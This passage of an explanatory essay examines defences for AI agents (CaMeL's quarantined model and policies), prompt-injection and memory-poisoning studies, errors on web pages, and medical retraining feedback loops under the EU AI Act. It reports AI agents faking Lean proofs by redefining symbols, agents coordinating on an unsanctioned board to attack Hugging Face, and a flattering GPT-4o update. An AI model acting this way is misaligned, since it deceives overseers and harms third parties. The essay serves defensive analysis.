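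An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan. It fetches the chat messages and passes them to a second, *quarantined* model. This model has no tools and can only supply the value missing from the plan, in this case an email address.

The interpreter attaches labels called *capabilities* to each value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. If the software later combines the address with other text, the labels carry over to the result.

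Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a small function that checks the tool, the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A policy might require a recipient's address to come from the user or another trusted source. Bob's address came from the chat, so under that policy the interpreter would refuse to send the message.

A planted message that tells the agent to forward the company's files has little effect here, because the plan has no step for forwarding files and the quarantined model cannot add one. An attacker can still post a false address for Bob, and the quarantined model may well extract it, so CaMeL needs policies as well as two models. However, the policy that blocks a message to the false address also blocks a message to a genuine address taken from the chat.

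### CaMeL's results and cost

In tests, CaMeL has been very effective against planted instructions, but agents that use it finish fewer tasks. Tallam and Miller report that it completes 67 per cent of tasks on AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers, with different models and settings, gave lower figures.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but the agent using it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks when not under attack. SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59 of the 97 but let a few attacks through. CaMeL may have completed fewer tasks because the researchers had to adapt it to their test software.

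Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49. Its policies blocked at least 17 of the tasks it failed. In another 22, the policies allowed the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted. A stronger planning model would probably fix some of those.

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policies on, using either of the two models tested. For a different system with similar policies, the number of completed tasks fell from 15 of 21 to 8. Some of the lost tasks require what a secure policy forbids, such as sending a message to an address from an untrusted page. A user could confirm such steps, but that brings back the problem of too many approvals.

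The design also uses more tokens. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. The same study tested a simpler *sanitizer*, a model that cleans tool results before the agent reads them. The sanitizer needed about half the input tokens of an undefended agent but 2.67 times the output tokens, and it stopped attacks about as well as the more complex design, or better, on that benchmark. However, a sanitizer reads the hostile text itself, so an attacker who adapts could try to fool it too.

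*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the privileged model plans in advance, so it has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. The researchers therefore had to add a description of the output format to every tool. That is a modest, one-time job for a bank's transaction list, but an agent that clicks through a computer's menus needs a long plan to cover every screen it might meet. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), running CaMeL on 17 such tasks cost $5.40, or about 32 cents a task. Adding a check against each web page's underlying structure raised the cost to 68 cents a task.

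CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they miss faults in the order of steps. Nikolaou and colleagues added software that checks the whole plan before it runs. For example, it can reject a plan that disconnects a company computer without first asking for approval. It caught all seven unsafe plans the researchers wrote for a security team's agent, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the result is better evidence of what the extra check adds than of how often CaMeL would fail.

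Text that an agent writes for a person can also cause trouble. If a document contains an instruction to forward the document to an outside address, an agent's summary might repeat the instruction, and a busy employee might follow it. Tallam and Miller recommend checking the agent's final answer for this reason.

### False and out-of-date pages

CaMeL would stop the hidden demand for a verification fee from adding a second payment, because the privileged model finishes its plan before the agent opens the shop's page. But if the page lists the wrong part number, the quarantined model copies it accurately and the interpreter labels it as coming from the parts shop. The agent can't buy anything if the policy forbids orders based on web pages, but if the policy allows the order or the owner approves it, the café gets a pump that doesn't fit.

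The label is accurate, but it records only where the part number came from. Provenance records for training data have the same limit.

Training a model to resist injection doesn't help either, because the page contains no injected instruction. Success rates such as those in the Gray Swan benchmark measure how often an attacker gets an agent to obey, so they leave out cases where an agent resists every attack but still orders the wrong pump.

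Honest mistakes may well be more common than attacks. If 2 per cent of shop pages have a significant error and the café's agent places 50 orders a month, it will get one order wrong each month on average. If the agent also checked each part against a second source with independent errors, both would be wrong for only 0.04 per cent of parts, or about one order every four years. Shops often copy the same supplier's list, though, so their errors may not be independent. The manufacturer's parts list would be a better second source than another shop.

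For information that goes out of date, such as prices and stock, the software can reject any page without a recent timestamp. It can also compare a value with a fixed limit, which is how the £60 cap works. The owner can reduce the harm from remaining errors by letting the agent buy only from shops that accept returns.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work together, the output of one becomes a deployment input for another. An agent may then copy a bad example without being told to.

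According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, for example, 100 agents in a Google DeepMind experiment worked on mathematical problems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A filter blocked four Lean commands that could be used to cheat, but one agent found that a fifth, which changes what symbols mean, still worked. The agent could use it to redefine the terms of an unproven conjecture so that the statement became trivially true, without changing the text that the checker examined.

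The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, so agents looking there for good techniques found fraudulent ones. The group had solved 37 problems honestly. According to the technology site tbreak, it then used the trick to get fraudulent proofs of the remaining 34 accepted in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected by checking proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

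Training the agents not to cheat might have helped, but the operators could also have controlled what entered the library. A stricter proof checker would have rejected the first fraudulent proof before other agents saw it. The operators could have held new proofs for review, or let an agent that found a fake withdraw it until someone had looked at it.

It is less clear how strongly bad examples affect agents outside planned experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents would probably have found the board only if they were already looking for ways to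 cheat, so some of them may have needed little persuasion.

### Official guidance and responsibility for a web page

In the NCSC's advice, David C assumes that prompt injection will sometimes work and tells developers to rely mainly on safeguards that don't use a language model, such as fixed limits on tools. Developers should treat training and detection as ways of making an attack harder. Organisations should keep enough records to recognise an attack, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. They should also investigate failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several attempts. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

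This is advice, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also voluntary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped create the Gray Swan benchmark. Buyers can ask for a figure from the benchmark, but it has no pass mark.

It is still unclear who is responsible when an agent acts on content from a third party's web page. The person who planted hidden text is the obvious culprit, but may be anonymous or in another country. The site's owner may not know the text is there, since a visitor could have put it in a product review. If the page contains only an honest mistake, there may be no culprit.

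The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them resistant to manipulation, and makes deployers of those systems responsible for inputs to the extent that they control them. Ordering dishwasher parts is not a high-risk use, so neither duty would protect the café owner, who would have to rely on contracts and general consumer or liability law.

A sensible division of responsibility would follow what each party can control. The developer can train the model, run detectors and publish test results that describe the attacker used in the tests. A business that deploys the agent can decide which sites it may use, how much it may spend and which actions need approval. Neither can guarantee that a third party's page is true, so somebody has to decide in advance which actions are too risky to base on a single page.

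The café owner would also need a copy of the page as the agent read it, because the shop may have corrected the part number by the time the wrong pump arrives.

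## Inputs that are stored, retrieved or used for retraining

The café's agent might also save the wrong part number. Even if the shop corrects its page, the agent could order the same wrong pump a year later without reopening the page. The part number arrived as a deployment input, but once saved, it can affect later outputs much as a fault in the training data would.

The formula for a model can include stored material as a separate term:

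*y* = *f*(*x*, *m*; *θ*),

where *x* is the new request, *m* is whatever the software fetches from storage and adds to it, and *θ* is the parameters. A false entry in *m* can last as long as a fault in *θ*, although nobody has retrained the model. A developer can also put stored inputs into a later training set, and they then change *θ* itself.

| Route | What is stored | How long it acts | Changes *θ*? | AI Act duty that seems to apply |
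|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Documents | Until someone replaces or removes them | No | Article 26(4), if the system is high-risk |
| Agent memory | Facts, past actions, procedures | Until it expires or someone deletes it | No | Articles 15 and 26(4), if high-risk |
| Conversations used in training | Messages and ratings | As long as models trained on them are in use | Yes | Article 10 if high-risk; Article 53 for general-purpose models |
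| Outcomes used in retraining | Patient records and diagnoses | At least until the next retraining | Yes | Articles 10 and 15, if high-risk |

### Documents kept for retrieval

Suppose a hospital lets a language model search its treatment guidelines. Software splits the guidelines into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a doctor asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way and adds the closest passages to the model's input. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a passage *d* is

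*q*·*d* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. This measures whether a passage is about the right subject, but not whether it is correct. A withdrawn sepsis guideline could score higher than its replacement if its wording happens to be closer to the doctor's question.

An attack can succeed by poisoning only a few stored passages. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with less than 0.1 per cent of the store poisoned, which is fewer than ten passages in 10,000. However, the attackers in that experiment could write directly to the store, and a hospital can restrict who does that.

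The hospital can also date its documents and replace an old one in minutes, without retraining the model. Article 10 does not cover the store, because nobody uses the documents to set the model's parameters or test it. Article 26(4) fits the store better than the open web, since the hospital chose the documents.

### What an agent remembers

An agent's long-term memory, unlike its short-term memory, persists across sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides long-term memory into facts, records of past actions, and procedures that the agent can reuse. The café's agent might store a part number, a record of the last order and a list of steps for buying parts. According to the paper, current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

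Businesses already try to plant claims in AI assistants' memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using 50 different prompts that told assistants to remember claims, such as that a company was a trusted source. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Microsoft counted attempts, so its figures don't show how many assistants stored the claims.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested what happens when an outsider sends false information to an AI office assistant. In one example, an email claimed that a colleague's address had changed. The researchers ran 16 scenarios on five memory systems with four language models, starting each time from a simulated week of emails and meetings. The agents stored the false information about 98 per cent of the time. When the user later made an ordinary request, the agents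 acted on it about 60 per cent of the time.

Prompt injection detectors did little to stop this. One trained detector caught none of the messages. ChatGPT, when asked to look for injections, caught 85 per cent of those worded as orders but only 6 per cent of those that made false claims or polite requests.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in the result of one tool call, never repeated it, and tracked its effects through longer sequences of tasks. Depending on the memory system, the instruction affected at least one later task in 15 to 46 per cent of sequences. When the researchers tailored the wording to each system, the range rose to between 30 and 71 per cent.

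The effect was weaker when the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, because the planted entry competed with more material. The tailored instruction then affected at most 5.3 per cent of later tasks, but with one system it affected at least one later task in 45 per cent of sequences. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to each task for an agent that someone has used for months. These experiments planted instructions, so they provide less evidence about how long a false fact would last.

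### Source labels, expiry and deletion

A memory system can attach a source to each entry and trust some sources more than others. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* finds that a system that judges only the content is easy to fool, because a confidently worded falsehood earns high trust. It recommends taking the lower of two scores:

trust = min(source, content).

An email from a stranger that scores 0.9 for content and 0.2 for its source would get 0.2 overall. The agent's summary of the email has to keep the same limit, or it would look like the agent's own work. This scoring wouldn't catch the wrong part number if the system trusts the parts shop.

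Torres and colleagues built a defence that checks the source and possible harm of each entry before saving it, then screens entries again when the agent retrieves them. The strictest check let through about 15 per cent of the planted messages with three of the four language models, but 77 per cent with the fourth, a small Llama model. Adding the second screen cut the attack's overall success rate to below 12 per cent for the first three models and about 20 per cent for Llama, with little loss of accuracy in ordinary work. The attackers did not know about the defence, so a real attacker who studied it might do better.

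Expiry limits how long a false entry can affect an agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system in which trust in an entry declines as it ages. If trust halved every 90 days, an entry that started at 0.8 would fall below 0.3 after about four months. That rate suits a price but not a customer's nut allergy, so it should depend on the kind of fact.

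Deleting a planted instruction is difficult because agents make copies. After acting on the instruction, an agent may save a record of what it did, and that record can contain the instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tailored wording, 37 to 63 per cent of the tasks in which the planted instruction resurfaced involved a version saved in a later session. Deleting only the original entry would have left those versions in place.

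*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that every memory entry keep a record of its origin, even after it is summarized or merged, so that investigators can trace it. It also proposes testing whether deleted content can still resurface. According to *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), few studies address secure deletion or restoring memory to an earlier state. However, stored entries are at least readable. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that a fact held in a model's parameters may be impossible to inspect or remove directly.

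### Conversations used in later training

A chatbot's developer may train a later model on users' messages or on their ratings of the chatbot's replies. What the model learns then reaches everyone who uses it. Deleting a conversation after training does not change the model's parameters.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including the use of these ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. A check for false or malicious ratings would have missed the problem, since the ratings may all have been sincere.

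Conversations become training data under the AI Act once a developer trains a model on them. Article 10 then applies if the system is high-risk. For a general-purpose model, the public summary under Article 53 does not show what the model learned from the conversations. EU data protection law also lets people request the erasure of their personal data in some circumstances, but erasing data from a database is much easier than erasing it from a model's parameters.

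Models can also learn from the output of earlier models, for example when people publish chatbot text online and developers collect it for training. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that if each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, rare content disappears first and the text eventually becomes nonsense. They called this model collapse.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that keeping the original data largely avoids the problem. They proved this for a simple linear model. If each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the error after the first. If the output is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error after the first. They found the same pattern in experiments with language models. But old data help less when the world has changed, and a hospital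 usually retrains a model because its patients or treatments have changed.

### When treatment hides the warning signs

A medical model can make its future training data misleading by helping patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Staff respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure never falls. The record then shows a patient with all the warning signs and no bad outcome.

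Suppose a share *r* of patients with certain warning signs would deteriorate under usual care. If staff give extra treatment to a share *t* of them after an alert, and it prevents a share *e* of the bad outcomes, the share who deteriorate is

*r*(1 − *te*).

With *r* = 0.4, *t* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.8, this is 11.2 per cent. A model retrained on these patients, without treatment among its inputs, estimates the risk for patients with the warning signs at about 11 per cent. If the hospital's threshold for an alert is 20 per cent, the alerts stop. If staff then return to usual care, 400 of the next 1,000 such patients deteriorate instead of 112.

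Ordinary tests would probably miss the fault, because the new model's estimate is accurate for recent patients, whom staff treated after the old model's alerts. A change control plan could therefore approve the new model even with a strict pass mark, unless the test patients had received care without alerts.

Retraining can also reinforce a prediction that helped cause the outcome it predicted. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that denies a form of life support to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent. The model gives transplant patients with severe lung failure a 9 per cent chance, so they are denied the treatment and die. After retraining on these outcomes, the model gives similar patients no chance of survival, even if the treatment has improved in the meantime. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that such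 a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients.

In 2023, Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects with records of 130,000 critical care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports results for three scenarios. When a hospital used a model to predict death and then retrained it once, the model lost 9 to 39 per cent of its specificity and so raised more false alarms. When a hospital used a kidney model and then trained a new model to predict death, the new model lost 8 to 15 per cent. When it used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent.

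The second result means hospitals could have this problem even if they never retrain a model on its own effects, because preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths. But this was a simulation, and the loss in a real hospital would depend on how often staff act on alerts and how well the treatment works.

### Retraining after a model has changed treatment

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems track which patients a prediction has affected. A developer could then leave those patients out of the next training set, but this would remove most high-risk patients, and the few who remained might be unusual.

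*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines another option, which is to withhold the model's scores for a random group of patients and retrain the model on that group's data. The scores can't influence these patients' outcomes, so the data is clean, but the patients lose any benefit from the alerts. In the example above, withholding alerts for 50 of the 1,000 patients would lead to about 14 extra cases of deterioration.

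Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose a correction that doesn't require withholding alerts. They estimate the share of alerts that would have been right without the model's influence as

observed share − *C* / *P*(*A*),

where *P*(*A*) is the share of all patients with an alert and *C* is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model caused. If the 1,000 patients above were the only ones with alerts among 10,000, *P*(*A*) is 0.1. Staff prevented 288 bad outcomes, so *C* is −0.0288. The formula gives 0.112 + 0.288 = 0.4, the original risk. The method worked well in simulations, but a hospital has to know how effective the treatment is, and it can't fully test the assumptions behind that estimate. The correction also measures the old model's accuracy and doesn't tell a developer which individual patients would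 have deteriorated.

Scotland has faced this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year and covers almost the whole population. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained the fourth version on records of about 4.8 million people. Family doctors could already see scores from the third version and may have helped high-risk patients avoid admission, which would make those patients look safer in the new training data. The researchers suggested showing doctors the higher of the two versions' scores. This slightly reduces accuracy but protects patients whose risk the new version underestimates. It also requires keeping the third version, which dates from 2012, in use.

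### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that "possibly biased outputs" will affect the system's later inputs. It must also take appropriate measures against any remaining feedback loops.

This wording doesn't fit the medical loop well. A manufacturer that retrains a locked model once a year could argue that the system doesn't continue to learn, and that the old model's outputs were not biased because its warnings were correct. Article 10 is a firmer basis because it applies to the new training set and requires the provider to look for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs.

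An agent's memory fits the words about outputs and inputs much better, since the agent writes an entry and later reads it back. It is less clear whether an agent with fixed parameters "continues to learn". Suppose a hiring agent records that two people from a certain college left their jobs early, and then ranks other applicants from that college lower. Its behaviour has changed as much as if someone had retrained it. The Act's preamble describes adaptiveness as a self-learning ability that lets a *system* change while in use, which supports applying the rule to memory. On a narrower reading, a provider could avoid the rule by storing what the agent learns as text.

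A retrieval store that only staff can edit does not count as learning under either reading. But if a hospital files AI-written summaries in the records that the model searches, a mistake about an allergy in one summary can reappear in the next. This is the kind of feedback loop that Article 15(4) describes, and the hospital could reduce it by labelling AI-written text or excluding it from searches.

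A false fact planted by an outsider does not start as the system's own output, so Article 15(5), which requires resistance to outside manipulation, is more relevant. An honest mistake like the wrong part number involves no attacker, so in a high-risk system the deployer's duty under Article 26(4) would be the most likely to apply. If the deployer can open the agent's memory and correct the entry, it would also have clearer control over that entry than over a live web page.
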